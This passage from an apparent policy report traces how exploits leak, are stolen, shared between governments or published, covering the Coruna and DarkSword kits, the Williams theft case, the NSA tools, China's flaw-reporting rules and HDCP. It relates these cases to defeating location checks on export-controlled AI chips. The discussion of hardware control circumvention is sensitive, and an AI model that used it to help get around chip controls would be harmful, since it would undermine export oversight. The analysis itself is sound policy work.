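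This makes it unlikely that somebody captured the Triangulation exploit from a victim's phone and built Coruna around it. A captured exploit is compiled code, which a good engineer can copy and alter but can't simply recompile from the same source code as new exploits. Whoever maintained Coruna until at least the end of 2023 had either written the Triangulation exploit or obtained its source code. Kaspersky assumes that the whole kit is a later version of the framework behind Triangulation, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't establish who wrote it.

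Google says it "is unclear" how the Coruna kit changed hands. The surveillance company might have written it, licensed it or bought it second-hand. The Russian group might have bought it from the same supplier, stolen it or got it through a broker. Nobody has published evidence of how the criminals got it.

### DarkSword

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described another iPhone exploit chain held by several actors. iVerify (2026), a phone security company investigating it at the same time, found it through a suspicious address on the server the Russian group had used for Coruna.

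| First seen | User | Targets | iOS versions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | An unidentified group | Saudi Arabia | 18.4 at first, then up to 18.7 |
| Late November 2025 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | Turkey | 18.4 to 18.7 |
| December 2025 | The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna | Ukraine | 18.4 to 18.6 |
| January 2026 | Another customer of PARS Defense | Malaysia | Not stated |

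Google reported DarkSword's six flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple had fixed most of them by then or soon after, and fixed the rest in early 2026. So for part of this period several unconnected groups held an exploit chain that still contained zero-days, and any that had paid for exclusivity did not get it.

The copies also differed in ways that suggest a common supplier. The group in Saudi Arabia had code that sent some phones the wrong exploit and did not account for iOS 18.7, which had been out for two months. Google inferred that somebody else had written that version of the code months earlier. PARS Defense's version sent phones the right exploit and was better hidden. The Russian group started later than both, but its version did not support iOS 18.7, as if it had received an older edition. Each group added its own spying software to the chain. Buyers can evidently use a chain like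 this without the skill to write it or even install it properly.

Criminals soon began using both kits. Justin Albrecht of the security company Lookout described "a verified pipeline of recent exploits" reaching people who were after money, according to Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026). Lookout and iVerify estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running iOS versions exposed to DarkSword. Copies of both kits leaked, which made them even easier to use.

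By November, iVerify was finding 1.07 infections per 1,000 free checks by consumers, and it attributed about 75 per cent of its detections to criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) also reports that criminals had used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. The infection rate may be too high for iPhones in general, because iVerify sells protection against such attacks and people who check their phones for spyware are not a random sample. Those biases are less likely to account for the shift from governments to thieves. Two years earlier, iVerify found 2.5 infections per 1,000 devices with Pegasus, which is sold to governments, though many of the people who checked their phones then had reason to expect spies.

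Online advertising is now one way of delivering the kits. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied more than 480 advertising domains, aimed at over 47 countries between May and November 2026, to an operation that used exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families, none of which its operators had written. Other criminals buy expired web addresses that legitimate sites still load, and sell the resulting traffic, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). On 30 November WhatsApp said it would make users of vulnerable iPhones update iOS before they could keep using the app. It didn't say which exploits prompted this, though The Hacker News thinks these two kits are likely.

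Google also warned that several groups now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly found flaws. This effect matters more for chips. A leaked kit reduces the work of finding and building the next exploit, even for people who never had the original kit. If AI chip makers fixed one weakness but kept much the same design around it, someone with a leaked break would have a large head start on finding another.

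### The manager who sold eight exploits

Nobody outside the trade knows how Coruna and DarkSword got loose. In the case of Peter Williams, a court has established the first step.

Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and a few of its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He signed several written contracts, worth up to $4 million in total, that provided for a payment on delivery and further payments for support. He received about $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to give up the $1.3 million, a house and his watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager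 for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The department did not name the broker, but the Treasury did the same day, when it imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, the firm with the $20 million price list, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. TechCrunch found in the court papers that Williams had recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians.

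Williams was paid an average of $162,500 per component, and would have received $500,000 per component if he had collected everything the contracts offered. His employer put its loss at $35 million, or nearly $4.4 million per component. His price is a poor estimate of what the exploits cost to develop, because a thief doesn't pay for the search and the lowest price he will accept depends on the risk. Suppose a thief thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and would pay $5 million to avoid the consequences. Any sum above $500,000 for the whole lot then leaves him better off, whether the exploits cost $1 million to develop or $50 million. He also can't shop around as freely as a legitimate seller, and a buyer who guesses that the goods are stolen will offer less.

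The $35 million is the company's loss, not its development cost. The loss may include sales the company can no longer make, and an exploit that several allied governments would have bought can be worth far more than it cost to develop. But a company that had already earned back its investment might count its loss as less than it had spent. These were also components, and a buyer might need several others to make a working chain.

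Operation Zero paid less than 4 per cent of what the theft cost the owner. Theft can push the price of a break far below the cost of finding it, so a medium-sized criminal business may be able to afford a break that only a rich state could have developed. Intermediaries then have a strong incentive to resell it. A promise of exclusivity is worth little for stolen goods, because a cheated buyer can't sue and may never find out.

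### Was Williams the source of Coruna?

Several people have linked these two stories. Smalley writes that Coruna was stolen from a defence contractor and that there is a direct tie to Williams's actions, but she gives no evidence for the tie. TechCrunch reported in March 2026 that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit, and that one of them recognised the name Coruna.

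The circumstances are consistent with Trenchant having written Coruna and Williams having sold it. The developers' comments are in fluent English. Williams stole from 2022 to 2025, including the period when someone was still adding to Coruna. His buyer was Russian, and a Russian group was using the kit by the summer of 2025. If Trenchant did write Coruna, Kaspersky's comparison of the code would suggest that an American agency or a close ally used Trenchant's tools to carry out Operation Triangulation, which would fit with its targets being in Russia.

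But the evidence that Coruna leaked through Williams has large gaps. In its account, the Justice Department doesn't mention Coruna or say which products the eight components attacked. The earliest known user was a surveillance company's customer, several months before the Russian group appeared, so the kit must have reached a surveillance company. A sale to Operation Zero explains that only if Operation Zero or one of its customers resold the kit. The eight components are also fewer than Coruna's 23 exploits, although one component might contain several. The claim that Trenchant wrote some of Coruna depends on two unnamed people. Trenchant quite likely did write some of it, and Williams plausibly leaked it, but a separate leak would fit the known facts about as well.

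Even leaving Coruna aside, the Williams case is worrying for a government that wants to keep a break of a governed chip to itself, because nobody had to defeat his employer's security from outside. Every person a state needs to find, maintain or use a break is another person who could do what he did.

### Copying the attacker's weapon

A holder can also lose exclusive control of a break by using it. The holder has to send the exploit to the target's computer, and a target who is watching may capture a copy.

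In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it called Buckeye had used tools from the Equation Group, which most researchers take to be part of the NSA. Buckeye was using them against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium by March 2016. A group called the Shadow Brokers did not publish NSA tools of the same family until April 2017, so Buckeye could not have got them from that leak. Buckeye's version of one tool, a backdoor called DoublePulsar, also differed from the published one and supported newer versions of Windows.

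Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely seen the tools in an American attack and rebuilt them from recorded network traffic. It had less evidence for the two other explanations it considered, a badly protected American server and a disloyal insider. Buckeye never seemed to have the rest of the American toolkit, which fits the idea that it captured only tools used against it. It had also paired the American backdoor with its own exploit tool, which used a Windows flaw unknown to Microsoft until Symantec reported it in 2018. The group disappeared from view in mid-2017, but its exploit tool appeared in attacks until late 2018, presumably because somebody else had it by then.

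Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a similar case in February 2021. Microsoft had attributed a Windows zero-day to another Chinese group, APT31, when it fixed the flaw in March 2017. Check Point compared the exploit with the published NSA files and concluded that it was a copy of EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013. APT31 had cloned EpMe in 2014 and used the copy, which Check Point named Jian, from 2015. Check Point didn't know how APT31 got the original. It suggested that the group may have captured it during an American operation against a Chinese target, on another network that both sides had entered, or by breaking into the Americans' own systems.

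The NSA was presumably among the most careful holders of exploits, yet in the Jian case a rival apparently had its exploit for about two years without any public sign that the NSA knew. A "nobody but us" weakness stops being one when a rival receives a working sample, unless using it also requires special equipment.

Commercial exploits spread similarly. In August 2024 Google's analysts reported that attackers had planted iPhone and Android exploits on Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. They attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that two surveillance companies, Intellexa and NSO Group, had used earlier as zero-days. The attackers started using them about two months after the makers' fixes, on people who had not yet updated.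 Google didn't know how the attackers had obtained the exploits. They could have captured or bought them, and they may have done some of the work themselves, since the code was adapted in places.

Capture is a smaller danger for a break of a governed chip, at least when the chip's owner uses the break. NSA exploits have to run on the enemy's machine, where they can be captured. The owner of a smuggled GPU applies the break on his own premises, and the server that checks the chip's location receives only the chip's answers. An extracted key that signs false answers never has to leave the laboratory. The risk returns if the state gives smugglers a program or device that they can copy. Even a service that unlocks chips for smugglers would be safe only if it left nothing in the hardware for a customer to find.

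### Can governments restrain the trade?

Some governments and researchers think, reasonably, that pressure can reduce this traffic. Most of the business depends on companies with offices, bank accounts and employees who want to travel, and governments are its main customers. Governments can therefore refuse to buy from careless sellers, deny export licences and punish insiders. If the expected punishment in the earlier example rises from $5 million to $20 million, the thief's minimum price rises from $500,000 to $2 million, and fewer brokers can afford to buy from him.

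The main diplomatic attempt to limit misuse of commercial hacking tools is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in London in 2024. A conference in 2025 produced a code of practice for governments that is, in its own words, "voluntary and non-binding", and 27 countries have signed it. On 11 November 2026 a further conference adopted guidelines for commercial hacking firms. Representatives of 43 countries attended, and 14 governments endorsed the text, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan (Martin 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). Under the guidelines, firms should vet customers, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk, but there is no penalty for firms that ignore them.

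*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that Access Now, a digital rights group, had gone further and asked for compulsory kill switches in the tools. A kill switch would let the supplier disable an exploit that had reached unauthorised users, whereas the kill switches debated for AI chips would disable the hardware. A switch in the exploit might have stopped a surveillance customer from passing on a finished product, but it would have done little to stop anyone with the source code, who could remove it.

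The Pall Mall Process has not yet had a demonstrable effect. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries have no real mechanism for reporting what they have done, and that the process needs to show results soon. Lawfare doubts that governments can shape the open market without driving part of it underground, and recommends that the process cover tools that states develop themselves. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* forecasts that the industry will split, with some firms serving the signatories and others serving governments likely to abuse the tools. That seems the most likely outcome, because the trade is too spread out to close down. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors, suppliers and people connected with it in 42 countries.

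Sanctions have had slightly more effect. After the United States restricted American exports to NSO Group in 2021, the company ran into serious financial trouble, and L3Harris gave up an attempt to buy its technology when the White House objected. When the Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind Intellexa's Predator spyware in 2024, researchers who track Predator's servers saw many of them go offline, but its operators set up new ones within months. In October 2026 Apple warned people in 99 countries that mercenary spyware had targeted them, as Starks reported in another article. A round of warnings in April 2024 covered 92 countries. These counts depend partly on how well Apple detects attacks, but they give no sign that the trade is shrinking.

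Operation Zero is a harder target than either company, because sanctions can do little to its main customers. Sanctions can at most deter Western sellers and foreign banks and partners. The Treasury also sanctioned Advance Security Solutions, the Emirati firm that made the 2025 offer of $20 million for a text-message exploit. No public evidence shows whether either broker now buys less.

A break of a governed chip would probably fall outside most of these measures. The Pall Mall texts concern commercial tools for intruding on other people's systems, and a smuggler who unlocks his own GPUs is not doing that. A Chinese state laboratory would need neither a Western seller nor an export licence. The people American law can reach are those who work for the chip makers and their contractors, but the Williams case is only slightly reassuring about them. The new guidelines recommend encryption and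 continuous monitoring of who can use a firm's tools. Trenchant sold to intelligence agencies and must have had both, but prosecutors say Williams himself oversaw the investigation when the company realised that something had leaked.

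## Sharing of breaks between governments

The exploits that Peter Williams stole had several lawful users, because Trenchant sold to the US government and a few close allies. Governments also pass breaks to each other directly. Leaked and official documents show that the English-speaking allies have done so for years. There is much less evidence that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea do the same.

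### The Five Eyes

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications for decades as the Five Eyes alliance. Most of what the public knows about their exploit sharing comes from the files that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 and the CIA files that WikiLeaks published in 2017.

Snowden's files include a six-page assessment, dated February 2011, of firewalls made by the American company Juniper Networks. A firewall filters the traffic entering a network, so whoever controls it can get in. According to The Intercept's *NSA Helped British Spies Find Security Holes In Juniper Firewalls* (2015), GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could by then exploit 13 Juniper models. The assessment's author, an NSA employee working with GCHQ, wrote that technology sharing with the NSA had "improved dramatically" during 2010 and had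 opened several networks where GCHQ had "access primacy". That phrase probably means the British were better placed to reach those networks, in which case each agency had something the other lacked.

According to the assessment, any British effort against Juniper "must begin with close coordination with NSA" because Juniper was an American company. GCHQ might also have needed to do further reverse engineering on some firewalls, depending on their software version. The assessment is good evidence of a joint capability, but it does not establish which agency found which flaw.

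A spreadsheet in the CIA files lists iPhone exploits and where they came from. GCHQ discovered one, which attacked the phone's kernel. Motherboard reports that the NSA bought another, a remote exploit called Earth/Eve, and shared it with the CIA, and that GCHQ also worked on it. That purchase therefore served three agencies in two countries, so a seller who promises exclusivity to one government may in practice be supplying its allies too.

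The allies share know-how as well as code. In late 2011 and early 2012, a joint Five Eyes unit held workshops in Australia and Canada to look for new ways to exploit smartphones, as The Intercept (2015) reported from another Snowden document.

Contractors make some of this sharing unnecessary. In 2018 Vice reported that Azimuth Security, which was later identified as the firm that opened the San Bernardino iPhone, supplied Five Eyes agencies through a partner firm. L3, now L3Harris, bought both firms that year, and they became Trenchant. If five governments each pay a fifth of the cost of finding an exploit, none of them has to give it to the others. But they also depend on the same company's staff, and one thief can leave all five without their exploit.

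### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has acknowledged this. The Dutch may have helped too. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that their intelligence service had recruited the engineer who got the worm into the plant.

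The earliest known version spread only through files for the plant's control software. Later versions spread much more aggressively and used four Windows zero-days. In June 2010 a small Belarusian security company found the worm on a customer's computers in Iran. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. Microsoft fixed all four flaws by the end of the year.

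According to Sanger, American officials blamed the escape on a change the Israelis had made to the code. This is only the American account, and Israel has never given its own. Whoever was at fault, if two governments hold a working tool and either can change it or decide when to use it, the less patient one determines how soon that happens. Israel, which is within range of Iranian missiles, had more reason to hurry than the United States did.

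Kaspersky reported in 2015 that an older worm, which it attributed to the Equation Group, had used two of the Natanz zero-days since 2008. If Kaspersky was right, the joint operation also exposed exploits that the Americans had been using elsewhere.

### How the United States decides what to keep

An American agency that finds a flaw in a product is supposed to consult other agencies through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) before it keeps the flaw secret. "Equities" here means the interests a decision could harm. Under the VEP's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the government should tell the maker unless it has a demonstrable and overriding reason to use the flaw.

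Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

An agency submits a flaw that is new and not publicly known, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other members within one working day, and a member whose interests are affected has five working days to respond. Members who disagree with the recommendation discuss the case with the submitting agency. The board then tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and a member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should tell the maker within seven working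 days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.

To judge the case for disclosing a flaw, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and owners would install the fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military, and considers whether they could get the same result another way. The board also considers how companies and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. It might decide against disclosing a flaw in silicon, because telling the maker would protect only future chips.

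Short of full disclosure, the board can also restrict how agencies use the flaw, issue protective advice without explaining the reason, or inform allied governments at a classified level.

The charter recognises that agreements with foreign or private partners may limit what the government can disclose. If GCHQ tells the NSA about a flaw on condition that the maker is not informed, the board may have no power to disclose it to the maker. The exception makes allies more willing to share, but it can also make a flaw known to two governments harder to get fixed than a flaw known to one.

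A government can also avoid review of a break by buying only the result. In 2016 the FBI did not submit for review the method used to unlock the San Bernardino iPhone, because it had not bought the technical details. A state that used an ally's break as a service would also have no technical details to submit.

Few figures are public. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal 2023, ten of them reconsidered from earlier years. The government had presumably kept those ten at first. It does not collect figures on how many of the 39 the makers fixed. The number it kept is secret, as is the number that never went to the board because of what Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes as loopholes in the process. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 per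 cent of the flaws it reviewed in products made or used in the United States. If that share still held, 39 disclosures would mean the government kept only about four flaws. But the 91 per cent is the agency's own figure and excludes flaws it did not review.

Britain and Canada have similar procedures. GCHQ runs the British one, and its former director Robert Hannigan told The Cipher Brief that the staff who assess flaws discuss them with their NSA colleagues. *CSE's Equities Management Framework*, the published rules of Canada's Communications Security Establishment, lists among the factors to weigh whether an allied partner supplied the flaw and has already assessed it. That is about as close as any of the five governments has come to confirming officially that allies give each other flaws. The Canadian rules also cover flaws that the agency has "otherwise obtained", so a flaw supplied by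 the United States could in principle go before a Canadian board that wants to tell the maker.

### China's collection of other people's flaws

The American process applies to flaws that the government already has. China's rules, which took effect in September 2021, also give the government flaws that private companies and researchers find. A company doing business in China must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they may not publish code that exploits it. The rules also forbid them to tell any foreigner except the maker about an undisclosed flaw. A Chinese researcher therefore cannot lawfully sell an undisclosed flaw to a Russian broker, though Chinese officials could still share it with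 Russia.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, traced where the reports go next. The industry ministry must share them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that responds to computer attacks. CNCERT/CC has its own database, and the partner organisations with access to it include:

- the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service;
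- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem;
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack and defence in state-level hacking.

The MSS also runs a separate database, and 151 companies have agreed to supply it. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and deliver at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

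Cary and Del Rosso do not trace any one flaw from the industry ministry to a hacked computer, but there is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that reported flaws are used in attacks. In 2017 Recorded Future found signs that the MSS was holding back serious flaws from its public database while hackers used them, and the MSS later removed the old records. After the 2021 rules, new entries in a Chinese public database of flaws in industrial control systems fell from a few hundred a year to ten in 2022. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

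The government enforces the reporting duty. In 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in many other programs, and told its maintainers first. The industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently for not reporting the flaw promptly, according to the Atlantic Council.

CNCERT/CC also has incident-response agreements with at least 31 countries. The countries' names and the agreements' terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether CNCERT/CC gives or receives information about flaws under them.

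### The Tianfu Cup

Hacking contests are another source of breaks. In 2017 the founder of Qihoo 360 accused Chinese hackers of disloyalty for entering foreign contests, as 9to5Mac's *China secretly used an award-winning iPhone hack to spy on Uyghur Muslims* (2021) recounts. The Chinese authorities soon stopped hackers from entering contests abroad, and the Tianfu Cup became a domestic alternative.

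Qixun Zhao demonstrated the iPhone exploit chain that won the 2018 prize, which he called Chaos, on 17 November. Apple fixed its central flaw 66 days later, on 22 January 2019. That August, Beer (2019), of Google's Project Zero security team, described hacked websites that had used the same flaw against visitors' iPhones. Google's researchers noticed that the attackers' code closely resembled Chaos. MIT Technology Review later reported, in passages that Slashdot reproduced, that the attack on Uyghurs began right after the contest and lasted until the fix. It also reported that the US government had independently detected the exploit through surveillance and told Apple. Threatpost says Apple had already reached the same conclusion.

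No published document records the handover. The attackers could have found the flaw themselves, as another researcher did that December. But independent discovery would not easily explain why their code was so similar to Zhao's, and Zhao did not publish his method until after Apple's fix. Leaked messages from the contractor i-Soon offer some further evidence of a handover. According to Lawfare, its staff believed that exploits from the Tianfu Cup reached contractors through the provincial branches of the security agencies. The state most likely got the exploit from the contest, or from someone who had it because of the contest.

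Beer was puzzled that the attackers switched to this chain when they already had a working one containing flaws unknown to Apple. They may have expected Apple to fix the contest flaw soon. In that case, under Axelrod and Iliev's model, the better choice would be to use it first and save the existing chain.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

There is no well-documented public case of one of these four governments giving another a working exploit. They have supplied one another with drones, shells, oil and electronics, however, so it is natural to suspect that they also exchange exploits.

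The nearest thing to an example of one government sharing a break with another is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 that Russia had probably given Iran software for hacking the phones and computers of dissidents and adversaries. Such software might well contain exploits. But the report relied on anonymous people familiar with the matter, and nobody has published a sample of the software.

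Other cases are weaker evidence of sharing than they first appear. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, was using Iranian hacking tools. They concluded that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know, so this was theft. In March 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that 11 state-backed groups from all four countries had used the same weakness in Windows shortcut files. The trick was simple and anyone who received a malicious file could copy it, so its wide use is poor evidence of cooperation.

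A Chinese contractor might also sell an exploit abroad without the government's approval, which would be a leak rather than an exchange between states. Kozy (2022), a former FBI and CrowdStrike analyst, testified that the MSS ignores crimes its contract hackers commit for profit as long as they collect the intelligence it wants.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the four don't share breaks. The public learned about the Five Eyes exchanges largely because insiders leaked secret files, and no comparable leak has come from the Russian or Chinese services. The four do have good reasons for caution. In 2025 the New York Times described an internal document in which Russia's security service, the FSB, called China an enemy and worried about its spying. If a government gives an exploit to such a partner, the partner may use it against that government's own officials, who often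 carry the same phones.

### Why share, and why not

A government may share a break with an ally in exchange for money, a favour such as a base or a diplomatic vote, or one of the ally's own breaks. Pooling the work also means that neither side has to find every break itself. But the giver risks exposure, and if the ally's carelessness lets the maker find and fix the flaw, neither government can use it any more. The giver also loses leverage, because an ally that has the method no longer needs the giver's help.

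Schechter and Smith's formula, which values a break at the gain per use divided by the chance of exposure, gives a rough idea of what a government loses by sharing one. Suppose a break is worth $10 million a year to its holder while it works, and giving it to an ally raises the yearly chance of losing it by five percentage points.

| Yearly chance of loss if kept | Value if kept | Value if shared | Cost of sharing |
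|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $67 million | $33 million |
| 25% | $40 million | $33 million | $7 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $18 million | $2 million |

The figures are invented, but they show that sharing a short-lived break costs little and sharing a durable one costs a great deal.

Two allies can still gain by swapping breaks of equal value, because each then has two breaks, though both carry a higher risk. If the yearly risk before the swap is 10 per cent, each ally's holdings rise from $100 million to $133 million. If it is 5 per cent, they gain nothing, because each ally replaces one break worth $200 million with two worth $100 million each. In general, a holder gains only if the partner adds less risk than the holder already runs. With *d* as the yearly risk when a holder keeps the break to itself and *a* as the risk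 that the partner adds, 2 ÷ (*d* + *a*) is greater than 1 ÷ *d* whenever *d* is greater than *a*. This assumes that the two breaks open different things, since two ways into the same phone are worth much less than double the value of one.

AI may be giving governments more reason to share many breaks. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that faster discovery of flaws could reduce the stock that governments depend on. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the American process for keeping them. If others find and fix software flaws sooner, governments have less to lose by sharing them quickly. Governments may also need to share more, because each will have fewer exploits of its own.

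A government has more to lose by sharing a flaw in silicon than by sharing any other kind of break. It would keep its leverage by offering an ally an unlocking service instead.

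## Publication of breaks by leakers and researchers

Publishing a break alerts the maker, unlike selling it or sharing it with an ally. Attackers can then start using the break and the maker can start repairing the flaw, so the outcome depends on who is faster and whether the maker can repair it at all.

### The Shadow Brokers

On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, whose members nobody has publicly identified, published a large set of the NSA's Windows hacking tools online. Microsoft examined them the same day. Its *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) reported that earlier updates had already fixed most of the flaws and that the three remaining exploits did not work on any version of Windows the company still supported.

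Microsoft had fixed four of the flaws on 14 March, a month before the leak. One was used by EternalBlue, a tool for taking over other Windows computers across a network. Microsoft normally credits whoever reports a flaw, but it credited nobody for these four, and the Shadow Brokers had listed their tools in January. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) reported the resulting suspicion that the NSA had seen the leak coming. If the NSA did warn Microsoft, it disclosed the flaws only when it expected them to become public anyway.

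WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It struck on 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft's March update fixed the flaw and 28 days after the leak. It infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 trusts, and officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. Most of the health service's infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so installing the update would have protected them. A security researcher stopped the attack that evening by activating a kill switch in the program's code. The White House blamed North Korea and said the attack had "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

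NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm and wrecking the computers it reached. The White House attributed it to the Russian military, and the security company ESET put 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). NotPetya also infected Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, so the attackers evidently could not control where it spread.

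The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. Wired's list of the biggest victims includes losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The six companies on the list together lost about $2.3 billion. If foreign companies bore only a fifth of the damage, as ESET's estimate implies, the total would be more than $11 billion, so the White House figure is at least plausible. The leak can't account for all of the damage, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and so reached computers that had the fix.

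These attacks are the best-known evidence against publication, but the leak was an unusually harmful example. Microsoft had already fixed the main flaws and learned little from the leak, while attackers got working tools instead of a description of the flaws. The leak did lead to some further repair, since after WannaCry Microsoft issued the fix for Windows XP and other versions it had stopped supporting, as Trend Micro noted.

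### How attacks multiply

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured how attacks change when a flaw becomes public. They had records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners used Symantec's antivirus software and had agreed to report the program files they downloaded. For publicly known flaws, they collected the digital fingerprints of files infected by viruses that exploited each one. They searched the download records, which went back to February 2008, for those fingerprints. If a file had reached a computer before the flaw was disclosed, an attacker had used the flaw as a zero-day.

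"Before We Knew It" found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day exploiting these flaws, and the volume of attacks rose by as much as about 100,000-fold.

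The increase is real, but for most flaws it is probably smaller than Bilge and Dumitras measured. They counted different files, not victims, and criminals often repackage one exploit many times to get past antivirus software, though they doubt repackaging explains the whole rise. Their method also starts from flaws that ended up in viruses, so it omits those attackers ignored after disclosure.

Attackers have become quicker since then. In 2025 they began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before disclosure, according to Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. If attackers already know about a flaw, publishing it creates fewer new attackers, and the maker's repair matters more.

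Publishing a flaw leaves owners better off only if fixes shorten their exposure enough to make up for the additional attackers who learn of it. As a rough calculation, if half of the owners who have not yet installed a fix do so each month, the average computer is exposed for 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two months. If one owner in ten never updates and keeps the computer for five years, the average rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60, or 7.8 months, and those owners account for about three-quarters of it. Had the flaw stayed secret, every computer would have been exposed for all 60 months, though only to the few attackers who knew about it.

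Publication therefore reduces total attacks only if it multiplies the monthly rate of attack on an exposed computer by less than 60 ÷ 7.8, or about eight. Bilge and Dumitras's figures suggest the increase is often much larger. Owners who update within days still benefit, while those who don't are worse off. With a flaw in silicon, such as the one behind checkm8, exposure lasts 60 months whether or not the flaw is published, so any increase in attacks is a loss until owners replace the hardware.

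This reckoning assumes that owners want protection, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip would rather keep the flaw.

### A key that nobody could recall

HDCP, a system developed by Intel, encrypts the video signal between devices such as a disc player and a television, and checks that both are licensed. Each device has its own key, which a central authority calculates from a single master key. On 14 September 2010 news spread that somebody had posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*.

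The authority could reject a device whose key had leaked, but that no longer helped, because anyone could now calculate a new valid key. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten called HDCP "a dead letter, as far as security is concerned" in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*. The master key may not have been stolen, since researchers had shown in 2001 that anybody with a modest number of device keys could calculate it.

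Yet the leak changed little for most people. Felten expected the big manufacturers to keep buying licences. TechSpot reported that Intel was counting on its several hundred licensees and on American copyright law, which it threatened to use against unlicensed devices. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, passed on commentators' forecast that the key's main users would be unlicensed hardware makers, perhaps in China.

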